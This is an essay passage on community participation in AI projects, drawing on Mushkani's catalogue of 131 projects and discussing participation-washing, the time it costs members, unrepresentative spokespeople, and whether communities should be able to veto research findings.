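AI researchers have begun to record who shares decisions and when. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 AI projects with a documented way for affected people, their representatives or front-line workers to influence decisions. North America and Europe account for 65 of them. The United States has 35, Britain 16, Canada 13 and Kenya seven.

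Participation was most often recorded in defining the problem (85 projects) and in governance (72). Only 16 projects recorded it in training a model and nine in developing one. A project could count at several stages. This is encouraging for communities' role in setting the question, but less so for their role in the decisions engineers make later. In the loan app, engineers might treat the choice to score individuals as a technical detail of the model and make it without members present.

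Mushkani warns against treating the catalogue as a complete count. The searches relied mainly on English and German sources, and a project needed public documents to qualify. Informal schemes, work in local languages and projects that stay quiet for safety are therefore likely to be missing, and the share for North America and Europe partly reflects who has a website. For example, the catalogue would omit a women's group in western Kenya that made a lender change its app but recorded this only in its minute book.

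The catalogue also can't show how often participation is empty, because Mushkani excluded projects whose claims were only aspirational. It lists 39 projects as community-led and only six as public consultation, but those counts are weak evidence about AI projects in general.

### Cover, labour and gatekeepers

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for using a community's presence to legitimise decisions an organisation has already made. To counter this, Mushkani asks at what stage people participated, who they were, which decisions they could influence and how their input was turned into a decision. The European team could also name a decision that members reversed. If it can't, everyone may have agreed, but readers would have reason to ask whether the members had any influence.

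Giving people authority that can be taken back is an especially effective way to appear to share power while keeping it. Bhatt describes an online community with a white majority that appointed South Asian moderators to rule on disputes involving people of colour. By her account, the others respected those rulings only when they matched the majority's view. A research team would create the same problem if it followed a savings-group panel's advice only when convenient.

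Sharing decisions also takes time, and the people who could contribute most may have the least to spare. If 24 members each attended six two-hour meetings, they would give 288 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Bhatt eventually deleted a discussion server she had started for readers of her writing, partly because its members expected her to run it as a movement, largely without help. Researchers can pay members for their time and travel, as Uny and colleagues did. Payment is fair, though it may make poor members reluctant to criticise the people paying them. Members should also be able to hand back a decision they don't want, since many care more about the app being correct than about sitting on its committee.

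Another objection, which Táíwò also raises against deference, is that the people who speak for a community may not represent it. Giving such people authority as a council is riskier than having them as advisers, because they can then stop the team from hearing anyone else as well as mislead it. In the district where farmers run the groups, giving the officers control of the data would let them hide the fishing families' refusals.

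Dividing the shared authority would be better than abandoning it, which would leave the same officers as the team's easiest contacts. The officers could control the groups' accounts while each family controlled its own interviews, and fishing families could have their own say over findings about them. DeVito took this approach in the dating-app study, where the rules specified whose needs came first. It still relies on an outsider's judgment, because she must decide at the start who needs protecting from whom.

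### When a community can veto a finding

The hardest objection to sharing decisions is that it can compromise the research's independence. If the lender had the power to approve the team's draft, readers would rightly distrust the draft's praise of the app. They should be just as worried if a savings group had that power over criticism of its officers.

Researchers who depend on local goodwill may censor themselves even when no one holds a formal veto. *Navigating authoritarian politics* draws on interviews with 16 European and North American scholars doing health research in an authoritarian country. All accepted that politics matters to health, yet they were reluctant to address politically sensitive topics in their work. Local partners can face much greater danger. Taylor and colleagues note that naming local partners as authors may expose them to reprisals, and want them to be fully involved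 in deciding whether they are named.

Defenders of a veto can reply that borrowers may lose credit or their neighbours' trust because of a study they never asked for, while the lender mostly risks money. This is a good reason to let people refuse an interview, withdraw their own words or stop the team from identifying their group, but a much weaker reason to let the group's officers delete a finding about how they treat other members.

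Withdrawal can distort results too. Suppose members of 10 of the 20 groups report that officers shamed people who defaulted, and six of the ten groups withdraw after seeing the draft. The team is left with four cases in 14 groups, or 29 per cent instead of 50. If it reports that six groups withdrew, without revealing what they had said, readers can at least work out that the true share lies between 20 and 50 per cent.

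The team and the groups could agree on most of these decisions before the first interview. Members might get a month to correct facts and remove identifying details, and the right to publish a dissent alongside the paper. The team would keep the right to state its conclusions from the remaining data, and would disclose who had the power to approve any part of the work, whether a lender or a village. Some groups would refuse those terms. Under the argument from rights, the team could not then use their records, and would have to state in its guidance that it did not cover those groups.
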